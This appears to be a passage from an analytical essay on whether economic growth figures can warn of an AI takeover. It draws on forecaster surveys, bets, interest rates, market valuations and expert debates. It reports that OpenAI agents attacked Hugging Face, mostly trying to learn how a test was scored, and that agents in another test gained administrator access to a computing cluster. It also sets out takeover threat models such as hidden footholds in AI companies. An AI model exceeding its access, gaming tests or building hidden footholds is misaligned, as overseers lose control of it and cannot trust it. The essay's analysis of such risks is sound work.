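Industry data suggest that these gains haven't yet raised productivity much across whole industries. Soto and colleagues sorted American industries by how much of their work AI could affect. If AI use were raising productivity a lot, productivity growth should be speeding up in more exposed industries, such as finance and information, relative to less exposed ones, such as construction and hotels. Productivity does grow faster in the more exposed industries, but the trends in all groups have been fairly steady.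 Some of the gains may also be missing from the statistics for the reasons behind the J-curve.

AI's effects may be clearer among young workers. *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the labour market as a whole looks calm, but a dashboard run by Brynjolfsson and the payroll company ADP shows employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI shrinking by more than 4% a year. Carollo and colleagues describe the overall effects on jobs as small and somewhat mixed.

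### Why revenue isn't output

In the simple model that adds human and AI output, if AI output is tripling annually, it starts to add a full percentage point to world growth when it reaches about 0.5% of the total, or $500 billion a year. One possible comparison is the revenue of AI companies. Carollo and colleagues say the companies that produce AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a "noticeable fraction" of the American software industry's gross output.

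Ten companies as large as the fictional leader in *AI 2027* would together earn at most $450 billion in 2026, a little below the threshold. An industry can therefore produce several of the world's fastest-growing companies while its effect on world growth remains hard to see.

Revenue can overstate what AI adds. Suppose an AI company earns $40 billion and pays $25 billion of it to a cloud provider for computing. The AI company itself has added only $15 billion to GDP. Anyone who adds up the revenue of the AI company, the cloud provider and the chipmaker will count some of the same dollars three times. (Gross output has this problem too, because it includes the cost of inputs from other companies.)

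A sale to another business may also leave total output unchanged. If a law firm spends $1 million on AI, the AI company's revenue rises by $1 million, even if the firm does the same legal work for the same fees. If the firm replaces workers with the AI, GDP rises only if those workers produce something elsewhere.

Revenue can also understate AI's effect. The same law firm might get $5 million of additional work from its $1 million subscription. Soto and colleagues point out that AI's contribution may be spread across the industries that use it, where it is hard to identify as AI output. Free chatbots can save people time without earning anything. If users gain five times what they pay, AI revenue of $100 billion could correspond to $500 billion of output.

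People therefore can't use revenue to determine exactly when AI passes the threshold. It is still a useful early signal, because AI revenue can triple while world growth hardly changes. Revenue also shows whether customers find AI worth paying for, which investment figures don't.

### Twelve indicators of transformation

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Transformation Tracker* follows 12 American economic indicators that should change if AI is about to cause explosive growth. On 1 July 2026, the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

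| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; computing equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; two measures of productivity growth; energy use; two measures of how far capital can produce goods without labour |
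| Contradictory | None |

The lab fits a statistical model to each indicator's history before 2020, then simulates the values the indicator might have taken if it had stayed near its 2010 level. If the indicator's recent one-year average is in the top 5% of simulated values, the lab counts it as strong evidence. If it is in the next 15%, the lab counts it as mild evidence.

If nothing had changed, about 20% of the indicators, or two or three of the 12, should land in those top two groups by chance. Six did, but this is weaker evidence of an effect from AI than it seems. The simulations stay near the 2010 level, so an indicator that has risen steadily for decades can be rated strong without speeding up. The lab describes both of its strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends. The indicators also overlap, so a single boom in computer investment could raise several of them.

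The neutral ratings are more informative about the order of events. Output growth and both measures of productivity growth show no break from the past, so any change in investment hasn't yet affected how fast the economy grows. An earlier version of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Takeoff Tracker* also rated interest rates neutral and quoted the economist Phil Trammell as seeing little evidence of rapid automation in the data.

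Two of the other neutral indicators bear on whether AI could keep control after seizing it. They measure the share of spending on a product that goes to capital instead of labour, across its whole supply chain. A figure of 100% would mean that machines could make the product, and the machines that make it, without human workers. The figure for electronics is flat or falling slightly, so an AI that seized power in 2026 would still have depended on people for its chips.

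The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that workers received 52.7% of business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since its records began in 1947. An early stage of gradual disempowerment would look like this in the statistics, but capital's share was already rising before generative AI, so the figure can't show that AI is the cause.

### What the gap shows

Put next to each other, the two records look like this.

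| When | What AI could do | American economy |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Length of hacking tasks doubles every 8 months, by the institute's estimate | Growth of 0.2% in the fourth quarter; about 18% of firms use AI |
| Early 2026 | Revised estimate: every 4.7 months | Growth below 3.4% |
| April to June 2026 | One model completes the easier cyber range in 3 of 10 attempts | Growth of 2.2% |
| July to September 2026 | About 700 agents attack Hugging Face | Growth of 4.3%; output per hour up 2.4% on the year |
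| December 2026 | Two models have solved the hardest range in every completed run | No figures yet for the fourth quarter |

People have now observed very capable AI without faster growth, but losing control of AI before growth speeds up is still a prediction. The record supports one part of Kokotajlo's argument, that AI can become good at something dangerous well before it changes the growth figures. It provides much less evidence about how long an AI with dangerous abilities would need to bring about a point of no return, or whether it could do so at all.

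The record also rules out the strongest version of the claim, that people will lose control before AI has *any* large economic effect, because AI has already driven an investment boom and raised inflation. The weaker versions remain possible, because growth hasn't clearly passed 5%, let alone 9% or 30%.

The strongest evidence that control could be lost soon comes from Cotra, who proposed the first of the growth criteria in 2020 and helped investigate the July attack for METR. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that she wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. In the takeover she has in mind, agents first gain a lasting, hidden presence inside an AI company, then draw later, more capable models into the group. She thought agents would probably be able to establish such a presence within six months, by about the end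 of February 2027.

If she is right about the date, GDP growth is very unlikely to give any warning. It would have to rise from under 3% to 9% within a few months, and the official figures would come out even later. But her "50%" is a judgement about how the incident felt, and nobody knows how to measure how close a takeover is. The ability to establish a hidden presence also doesn't guarantee success, especially since OpenAI has announced changes to its testing and monitoring.

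People may not know straight away if an AI takeover has happened. OpenAI didn't discover the Hugging Face attack until 19 July, a week after most of the agents had stopped. By then, agents in a separate test had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the public evidence doesn't rule out a lasting foothold there, though he doubted the agents had one. Even a foothold would be far from a takeover, but the episode shows why growth figures are the wrong way to detect a takeover, since even perfect economic statistics wouldn't show who had access to that cluster.

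The same record also supports a calmer reading, in which AI takes a long time to come into wide use, as electricity and computers did, and people are still in charge of it. Zero Energy had no defenders. The July attack ended within days, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Most of the agents involved were trying to learn how a test was scored, not to gain power. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan hold a related view, that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has its effects.

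This reading explains the economic figures well but is less convincing about control. Slow adoption limits what AI does for customers, but the agents in July were running inside the company that made them, where AI gets computing power, access to code and long periods of unsupervised work before it reaches the rest of the economy. Slow adoption therefore can't explain why people stayed in control, if they did. The explanation would have to be the agents' limited aims and abilities, or security that had already failed once.

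The gap by itself doesn't favour either side much, because both expected ordinary growth at this stage. Christiano thought transformative AI was most likely to arrive in the 2030s, so growth of 2.5% in 2026 is consistent with his view. His view would look weaker after another two or three years like these, with hacking ability growing several-fold a year, agents working for longer without supervision and GDP growth staying below 5%. Kokotajlo's argument would look weaker if companies instead used AI so widely that GDP growth passed 5% while serious incidents remained rare and short. A rise that came only from building data centres wouldn't support Christiano's view in the same way, since his case depends on people having time to use weaker AI, and learn from it, before stronger AI arrives.

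## What forecasters and markets expect

Many experts expect AI to become far more capable by 2030 while the economy keeps growing at close to its usual rate. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 401 members of the public, and 38 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents about eight hours on average.

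### Capable AI in an ordinary economy

The researchers described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a good assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work, finishes years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today, but it counts even if nobody uses it.

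Respondents estimated the probability that a panel of experts would choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario 14% and the moderate one 47%. The table shows median forecasts of average American growth over five years.

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
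|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 59% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Overall, economists expect American GDP growth to stay close to its 2021–2025 average of 2.4%. Their median forecast is still well below 5% even if AI outperforms people at most work by 2030.

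The five-year averages could hide a late acceleration. If growth ran at 2.5% for four years and 6.5% in the fifth, the average would be 3.3%, which is what economists expect in the rapid scenario. But this can't explain their forecast of 3.5% for 2045–49, by which time AI would have been better than people at most work for about fifteen years. Economists gave forecasts for only two periods, so they might have expected growth to surge in the 2030s and then fall back, but the reasons they gave don't suggest this.

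They mostly pointed to slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and economists expected AI to take as long. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the survey, lists other reasons, including an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of power plants and chips. Respondents who expected unusually fast growth mostly thought AI would bring scientific breakthroughs big enough to outweigh these obstacles.

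None of these economists predicted that people would lose control of AI. But if they are right about growth, and AI in the rapid scenario could disempower humanity, as Davidson's estimates suggest it probably could, then any takeover would happen while growth looked fairly normal.

The economists' growth forecast of 3.5% may well be too low. In the growth models, growth exceeds 10% if AI does 30% of all tasks within a few years, so the forecast makes sense only if companies leave most of AI's abilities unused for a long time or if bottlenecks are much tighter than the models assume. AI experts' forecast of 5.3% fits the rapid scenario better, but it is still far from explosive growth.

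Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the economy in 2050 mainly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to it, rather than of how soon such AI would arrive. Christiano and Kokotajlo's dispute is also partly about AI's economic effects, since it depends on how long companies take to put AI to use.

Other groups disagree more about AI itself. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American adults and Anthropic staff. More than half of the staff thought AI could do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, but only 5% of American workers thought so about their own jobs. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. Anthropic's staff know more about unreleased AI than most people, but their work is unusually easy to automate,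 and they chose to join a company that expects rapid progress.

### How much weight the forecasts deserve

Only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey. The final sample includes two people from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel Prize winners. The researchers adjusted the economists' answers for experience and region, which made little difference. But no adjustment can show whether people willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI think differently about it from the experts who didn't take part.

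Respondents' record of forecasting AI gives some reason to raise the 14%. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

Forecasts of growth have so far been more accurate than forecasts of AI progress. American output was at most about 2.5% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, almost exactly what every group expected, while progress in AI beat most forecasts. This is some evidence for the economists' view that capability and output can diverge, but it covers only a short period.

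Later results from the same institute are similar. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that roughly four in five people in each group expected the world to have changed little by the end of 2030. The question was about how the world would look, not GDP. Their answers fit with a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress only if most people think AI can improve a great deal without changing everyday life much.

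Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave the $44 trillion figure for what he called an outlandish case, with conditions like those of a technological singularity. If he meant today's dollars, American output would have to grow about 8% a year for four years to reach that figure from its current level of about $32 trillion. That is slightly below the 9% that Kokotajlo had in mind.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the panel's forecasts for a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most things by 2030. In that scenario, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow 5% in 2050, more than double their recent rate, and gives only a one-in-ten chance of explosive growth of 10% or more.

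### Catastrophe in the forecasts

Karger and colleagues collected forecasts of growth, productivity, employment, inequality and the effects of policies, but loss of control isn't among the outcomes they report. The overall growth forecasts were meant to take everything into account, including disasters, and some economists mentioned that existential risk, war or social collapse could lower GDP. A few respondents who expected fast growth pointed out that the United States might no longer exist.

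Forecasters could predict ordinary growth and still believe that AI might well kill everyone, so almost nothing can be inferred from their median forecasts about how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Suppose a forecaster expects growth of 2.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and then decides there is a 5% chance that AI destroys the economy. The forecaster's median falls only to about 2.4%.

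For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, members of the regular panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The table shows the median expert's answers from May and June 2026.

| By the end of | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
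| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gives a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and a 10% chance of growth of at least 10% in that year. These figures don't show which would come first. The catastrophe might happen before fast growth, after it, or without it, so the chance that it comes first could be anywhere from zero to 5%.

Mass death is also a poor proxy for loss of control, because a small group could use AI to seize power without killing many people, and terrorists could use AI to kill many people without anyone taking over. The panel thought political change was more likely than mass death. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. Power can also shift without a coup, and in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts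 About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, almost all of the foreign policy experts agreed that AI companies are already gaining power relative to governments.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four leading AI models regularly estimate the chance of "AI-enabled human disempowerment" and other disasters. Their median estimate for an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people by 2050 is 6%, compared with 2% from human experts. The individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. AI models now forecast about as well as superforecasters on the institute's benchmark, but that benchmark can't test forecasts of something that has never happened. Asking AI models about the chance of an AI takeover also raises a possible conflict of interest.

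### Bets on growth

Growth is much easier to bet on than AI takeover. In August 2026, the economist Ben Moll and Andrew Ho bet that American output per person would not rise by 15% within any one-year period through the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen took the other side, putting up $60,000 against $240,000, according to the parties' terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). At these four-to-one odds, they would break even on average if the chance of such a rise were 20%.

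The bet compares each quarter's real output per person with the highest level reached at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession wouldn't count. The population includes only humans, even if official statistics someday count AIs too. The fast-growth side wins as soon as a qualifying figure is published, and the amounts rise with inflation.

More people have apparently joined the bet since. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes stakes of $80,000 from Moll against $20,000, and lists Dwarkesh Patel on the fast-growth side and Robin Hanson on the other. Both stakes are double those in Moll's original bet with MacAskill, so Patel may have added a bet of the same size.

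The terms have no clause about catastrophe, which changes what the odds mean. Let p be the chance that output per person jumps by 15% in time, and q the chance that a takeover makes money worthless before anyone has to pay. For each dollar at stake, the fast-growth side can expect to gain

4p − (1 − p − q)

because it wins four dollars in the first case, loses one if neither event happens, and loses nothing that matters in a takeover. This is positive when p is greater than (1 − q)/5. Someone who expects a 10% chance of a takeover should therefore accept the bet if the chance of fast growth is above 18%, not 20%. Takeover risk hardly affects the decision, so the decision reveals hardly anything about what the bettors think of that risk.

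Another bet pays out for either a catastrophe or a boom. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan agreed to pay Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, $5,000 if world output reaches four times its 2024 level, or falls to half of it, in any year through 2044. Otherwise Karnofsky pays $1,000, so he breaks even if the combined probability of the two outcomes is one in six. Quadrupling output by 2044 would take growth of about 7% a year.

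If misaligned AIs were producing huge amounts for their own purposes, perhaps in space, Caplan would count that output, although official statistics might not. In the wager described in *Explosive Growth Bet*, Matthew Barnett wins if either world output or world energy use rises 30% above its previous yearly peak by 2043. The energy condition could capture unmeasured output, because AIs would need energy for their factories whether or not anyone added up what the factories made.

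Some questions on the forecasting site Metaculus are about the order of events. Barnett asked whether growth would exceed 30% within 15 years of human-level AI. A similar question is how many years before or after artificial general intelligence (AGI) world output will first be 25% higher than in every previous year. The answers would help estimate the deployment lag, but they don't cover takeover. Replacing "AGI" with "takeover" in the second question would make it exactly the question Christiano and Kokotajlo disagree about, but its answer would be hard to decide.

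### Why a takeover is hard to bet on

Official GDP figures can settle a bet on growth, but no official figure shows whether an AI takeover has passed the point of no return. Judges who still had influence would have some reason to say that it hadn't. After an open takeover, there might be no judges, or the AI might control what they say. Forecasters who correctly predicted the takeover also couldn't gain money or reputation from it, so forecasting sites have trouble rewarding accuracy on this question.

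Part of the problem can be avoided. Forecasters could be asked about an earlier event that people could still verify, such as an AI keeping control of a company's computers for a month despite efforts to remove it. But people still wouldn't know how much further the AI had to go before a takeover. Forecasters could also predict what a panel of experts will say in a few years, but they would then be forecasting the experts' opinions.

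The payment problem is easier to solve, because the person who expects a catastrophe can take the money first. In 2017, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to return $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 2030. This is in effect a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Yudkowsky wouldn't have to repay it if the world ended, so he could accept a rate that would look bad to someone who expected to repay. If enough people thought this way, interest rates across the economy would rise.

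### Real interest rates as an early signal

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish developed this idea into a way to infer what markets expect from AI. They argue that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if investors expect AI to bring either explosive growth or extinction. Halperin also worked on the survey of economists.

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have less reason still. Both groups would rather spend or borrow. Lenders then become scarce and interest rates rise, possibly years before AI affects GDP. In the standard model, the real interest rate is roughly

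r = ρ + θg + x

where

- ρ is how impatient people are;
- g is the growth they expect in their own consumption;
- θ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them as they get richer;
- x is the yearly chance of extinction.

If θ is 1, expecting 9% growth instead of 3% raises the interest rate by six percentage points, and so does expecting a 6% yearly chance of extinction. A high rate could therefore be a sign of enormous change ahead, but people couldn't tell from it whether to expect a boom or a disaster, or which would come first.

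Chow, Halperin and Mazlish tested the growth half of the argument on the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, over the years when each had suitable bonds, and found that higher real interest rates tended to come before faster growth. For extinction, they cited older research suggesting that fear of nuclear war made people save less. Their evidence on growth comes from ordinary changes of a few percentage points, so applying it to growth of 30% extrapolates a long way. Still, the basic reason for saving less would apply even more strongly at that rate.

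Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low long-term real interest rates at the start of 2023 that markets didn't expect transformative AI, aligned or not, within about thirty years. They did not claim that markets were right. Someone confident that AI would arrive much sooner could bet against long-term bonds or borrow at the low rates, and would profit when other investors changed their minds.

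However, the signal is weak unless investors think AI is very likely to have these effects. With θ at 1, the standard model gives these increases in a 30-year real interest rate.

| What investors believe | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 20% chance that growth goes from 3% to 9% after ten years and stays there | about 0.5 points |
| 20% chance of extinction within 30 years | about 0.7 points |
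| 5% chance of extinction within 30 years | about 0.2 points |

If investors agreed with the experts who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% by 2050, long-term rates would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary movements. Low rates are therefore reasonable evidence that investors don't think a boom or extinction is very likely, but they can't rule out the risks that most experts describe.

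There are also good objections to the argument itself. Investors who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down. Others may save because they think wealth will buy influence after AI arrives, or because returns on capital will be very high. If most of the gains go to a few people, the typical bondholder won't expect to consume much more. And those most worried about extinction may own too little wealth to move prices, and banks limit how much they can borrow to act on that belief.

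The formula also fails to capture some losses of control. Investors who expect an AI or a small group to seize power, but also expect to stay alive and comfortable, have no particular reason to save less. The prospect of a takeover would change rates only if people thought it would kill them, make them much richer or cost them their savings, so gradual disempowerment might not change rates at all.

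The yield on 30-year inflation-protected American bonds rose from about 1.5% in early 2023 to about 2.5% in 2025. In the model, a rise of one percentage point would correspond to a 26% chance of extinction within 30 years, or a 38% chance of the boom in the table. AI probably accounts for only a small part of the rise. Central banks were fighting inflation, governments were borrowing heavily, and building data centres takes a lot of borrowed money even if no boom follows. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated real rates as "mild" evidence of transformation in July 2026, which is consistent with any of these causes.

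Daily changes in rates can better isolate the effect of AI news. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. Under the model above, this means the releases made investors expect less growth or less danger. Investors might also have feared for their jobs or found the new AI less impressive than they had expected.

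### The value of AI companies

Kokotajlo considered the market value of the leading AI projects a much better proxy than gross world product for how close the point of no return is. Share prices rise as soon as investors expect larger profits, whereas GDP rises only when companies produce more. Share prices can also rise a great deal while GDP growth is normal. For example, ten companies worth $5 trillion each, at 25 times their yearly profits, would together earn $2 trillion a year, or about 2% of world output.

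Share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates, because good and bad news move them in opposite directions. A simple formula values a company at next year's profit divided by (r + x − g), where r is the return investors require, x is the yearly chance of losing everything, and g is now the yearly growth of profits. A company that will earn $100 billion next year is worth $2.5 trillion if r is 8%, g is 4% and x is zero. Suppose investors then come to expect 6% profit growth and a 2% chance of catastrophe each year. The company is still worth $2.5 trillion, even though their expectations have changed greatly.

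Valuations also don't reflect some ways of losing control. A secret government project has no share price, and a private company's valuation changes mainly when it raises money. If a company keeps its best AI to itself, investors may not know what it can do. In *AI 2027*, share prices rise strongly in 2026, a year before people lose control, but investors don't learn that Agent-4 is misaligned until a whistleblower leaks the evidence in October 2027.

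Financial trouble could also lower valuations without any change in AI's abilities. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that American macroeconomists expect growth to continue and most often put the next recession in 2029 or later. They think the most likely cause is a collapse in AI spending. Technology companies make up between a third and half of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and the biggest cloud providers plan to spend $500 billion more on investment than in 2026. If lenders stopped financing these plans, share prices could halve even though the models already running in laboratories would be just as capable.

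High valuations of AI companies, reached while GDP growth was still ordinary, are useful evidence that investors expect AI to be very profitable. They don't indicate when a takeover might happen. Investors can be right that a technology will matter but wrong about when, as they were about the internet in 2000, and a company can be very valuable for decades without controlling anything beyond its market.

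## Which measure suits which question

Growth figures are a poor guide to when people might lose control of AI, but most people who use them have other questions. A finance ministry may ask whether it can afford its pensions, and a trade union whether pay can rise. Growth figures suit questions like these well, and none of the alternatives critics propose has all the same advantages.

### The case for growth criteria

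GDP growth is a concrete, public measure. Official statisticians publish GDP figures on a fixed schedule, and AI companies have no say in the methods, so people with opposite views of AI could agree on the terms of a bet on 15% growth.

GDP growth also reflects every paid use of AI, so nobody has to guess in advance whether AI will matter most in medicine, accounting or robotics. A list of indicators might leave out the use that turns out to matter. But GDP growth reflects everything else in the economy too, so a trade war could hide a percentage point of AI-driven growth, and a recovery from a recession could be mistaken for growth from AI.

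Demonstrations alone can't change the growth figure either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, notes that models often master leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release, and that test questions sometimes leak into training data. A model can pass a law exam and still be of little use to a law firm, whereas several years of 9% growth would require people to use AI for an enormous amount of work.

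For many purposes, growth also matters in itself, whatever causes it. Output rises by about 45% in 15 years if it grows at 2.5% a year, but it doubles if it grows at 5%. A finance minister would also care about how growth affects debt. Suppose a government owes 100% of GDP and borrows another 6% in a year when inflation is 2%. If the economy grows by 2.5% after inflation, the debt ends the year at about 101% of GDP. If it grows by 9%, the debt falls to about 95%.

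Output per person is still an average, so wages could stagnate while it rose. Statisticians can't add haircuts to software, so they calculate real GDP growth by averaging the growth of different goods, weighting each by its share of spending. As the economist Phil Trammell told Epoch AI, "real GDP is not a quantity". If people spend 1% of their income on legal advice and AI doubles the amount of advice in a year, that adds about one percentage point to growth. If the price then falls faster than the amount rises, legal advice becomes a smaller share of spending, and the next doubling adds less. Growth can therefore understate how much AI is doing, even when the statisticians make no mistakes.

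### Nadella's 10% test

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2025 that it was "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for companies to announce that they had reached artificial general intelligence. He then said, "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%." For developed countries, he wanted to see 5% growth after inflation.

The numbers are loose. Nadella suggested that developed countries were growing at about 2% before inflation and not at all after it, but American output had grown by about 2.8% after inflation in 2024. He also called his target the kind of growth the Industrial Revolution brought, though British output grew by only about 2% a year in the first half of the nineteenth century. The two targets don't fit together easily either. If developed countries produce 60% of world output and grow at 5%, the rest of the world has to grow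 at 17.5% for the total to reach 10%. (He may have meant 10% before inflation, which is a lower bar.)

Nadella was asking whether customers get enough value from AI to justify building more data centres, not defining what AI has to be able to do. He said the main winners should be the industries that use AI rather than the technology companies. World growth of 10% would mean about $10 trillion of additional output a year, so it is a demanding test of AI's usefulness, but it doesn't measure AI's power. An AI that could break into any company in the world would fail this test if nobody found much profitable work for it.

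### Explosive growth without a sudden takeover

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu consider explosive growth the most important development. They used to forecast AI progress at Epoch AI and then founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in rapid automation. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), they said they expected AI to be able to do every remote job by about 2045 or somewhat earlier, and the economy eventually to double every year or two.

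Besiroglu thinks the phrase "intelligence explosion" is as misleading as calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance. He would rather judge AI by its effects on the world than by whether it counts as superintelligent. An AI better than people at everything might change little if it were too slow or expensive, and growth could speed up dramatically before AI could do everything.

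This approach produces predictions that people can check. By some estimates, an Nvidia H100 chip performs about as many calculations per second as a human brain, and Besiroglu told the Dwarkesh Podcast that it costs about $30,000. If the chip ran software as capable as a brain and earned $50,000 to $100,000 a year, it would pay for itself in four to seven months. From this he estimates that the economy would double about once a year. He wants economists who cite bottlenecks to give a doubling time too, such as two years or five. His calculation is very rough, since it leaves out electricity and buildings, and wages would fall as more chips did the same work.

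Erdil adds that AI would increase labour and capital together. By his figures, output rises by about 50% if only the workforce doubles, by a little over 20% if only capital doubles, and by almost 90% if both double. China's boom came largely from rapid growth in capital, without a comparable increase in workers, so he expects AI to bring faster growth than China had.

In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy disagreed about how likely explosive growth would be once AI could do most or all human tasks. Besiroglu defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. He gave it a 65% chance, and Clancy gave it 10 to 20%.

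Erdil and Besiroglu worry much less about a sudden takeover. They expect AIs to work inside the human economy, because using existing supply chains is much more efficient than building separate ones. AIs that already received most of the world's income would gain little by seizing the rest and would damage rules that help them cooperate. Besiroglu also argues that different values usually lead to war only when combined with something else, such as one side misjudging the other's strength.

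Dwarkesh Patel replied that the East India Company could have kept trading with the Mughals but took over instead. He also said that people might give up control peacefully if they knew they were outmatched. Erdil conceded that AI would eventually run most of the economy and that AIs could probably take over if they coordinated. But he doesn't think biological humans need to make every important decision forever, and Besiroglu thinks a peaceful transfer is much less worrying. Part of their disagreement with Kokotajlo is therefore about values. The transfer they describe could still disempower people, but it would come after the boom and might leave them much better off.

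The factual part depends on whether AI can become dangerous without spreading through the economy. Erdil thinks wide use helps improve AI. For example, ChatGPT users sometimes choose the better of two answers, which gives OpenAI training data. If AI needs this kind of data to become dangerous, as well as better chips and everything that goes into making them, it will already have changed the economy by the time it is dangerous. Growth would then be a good warning sign even for loss of control.

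But Erdil grants that the loop in which AI improves AI could in principle be much smaller than the world economy. When Patel asked what would happen if AGI arrived in 2027, the answer was that AI would quite probably improve explosively through software alone, since there wouldn't have been time to build much more hardware. Their defence of GDP growth as a warning sign therefore depends on long timelines, and the evidence since then points to shorter ones. They expected that AI at the end of 2026 would be able to book a flight but would be far from using a computer as a person does. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated a multi-day attack on another company. Hacking is only one kind of remote work, but it matters particularly for questions of control.

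### What Cotra's condition fixes

Cotra's definition of transformative AI avoids one problem with using growth as a warning sign, because it is based on how fast the economy would grow if people used AI everywhere it was profitable. This sets the deployment lag L and the statistical delay s to zero in the earlier inequality. In the earlier example, faster growth appears in the statistics in 2037, two years after the point of no return. By Cotra's definition, AI becomes transformative in 2030, when it could first speed up growth, five years before the point of no return.

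The condition doesn't help if dangerous abilities come first. If an AI could win over a government in 2028, correctly dating AI's economic potential to 2030 wouldn't matter. The definition also leaves out AI that is dangerous but expensive. Few companies could profit from Kokotajlo's imagined AI that costs $10,000 an hour, so it wouldn't speed up growth tenfold even if all of those companies used it.

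A lower threshold would help somewhat, because AI that could raise growth to 9% should come before AI that could raise it to 30%. But nobody can observe how fast the economy would grow if people used AI wherever it was profitable. Economists would have to estimate it from models, which give widely different estimates of how much growth a given amount of automation brings. The condition removes the deployment lag, but it also removes the concreteness that made growth an attractive measure.

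In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) later proposed a milestone that isn't based on GDP growth: a population of AIs that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. She considers this plausible within five to ten years. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she says that AIs would seem to need self-sufficiency to wipe out humanity. The milestone directly addresses the objection that a takeover needs its own economy, but it is a poor early warning. Cotra calls it a "pretty late milestone" and thinks weaker ones will matter more for policy, such as those based on how many people a given number of AIs still need, and whether those people need expertise or can just follow the AIs' instructions.

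### Can anyone score Kokotajlo's five conditions?

Kokotajlo instead proposes judging takeoff by the five conditions described earlier: warning shots, diverse AIs, widespread worry, several leading projects and a world that has already become strange. He admits that this definition is imprecise, but he would rather work hard to make it precise than settle for an easier one that measures the wrong thing.

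One objection to this measure is that nobody can score it. Researchers could count serious incidents, poll the public and list the companies close to the frontier, but people would disagree about what to count. The July attack looks like a warning shot, for example, but a sceptic might call it a security failure because most of the agents involved were trying to find out how a test was scored. A total score would also hide important differences. A world with many warnings and one dominant developer could get the same score as a world with ten developers and no warnings, though the two would need very different policies.

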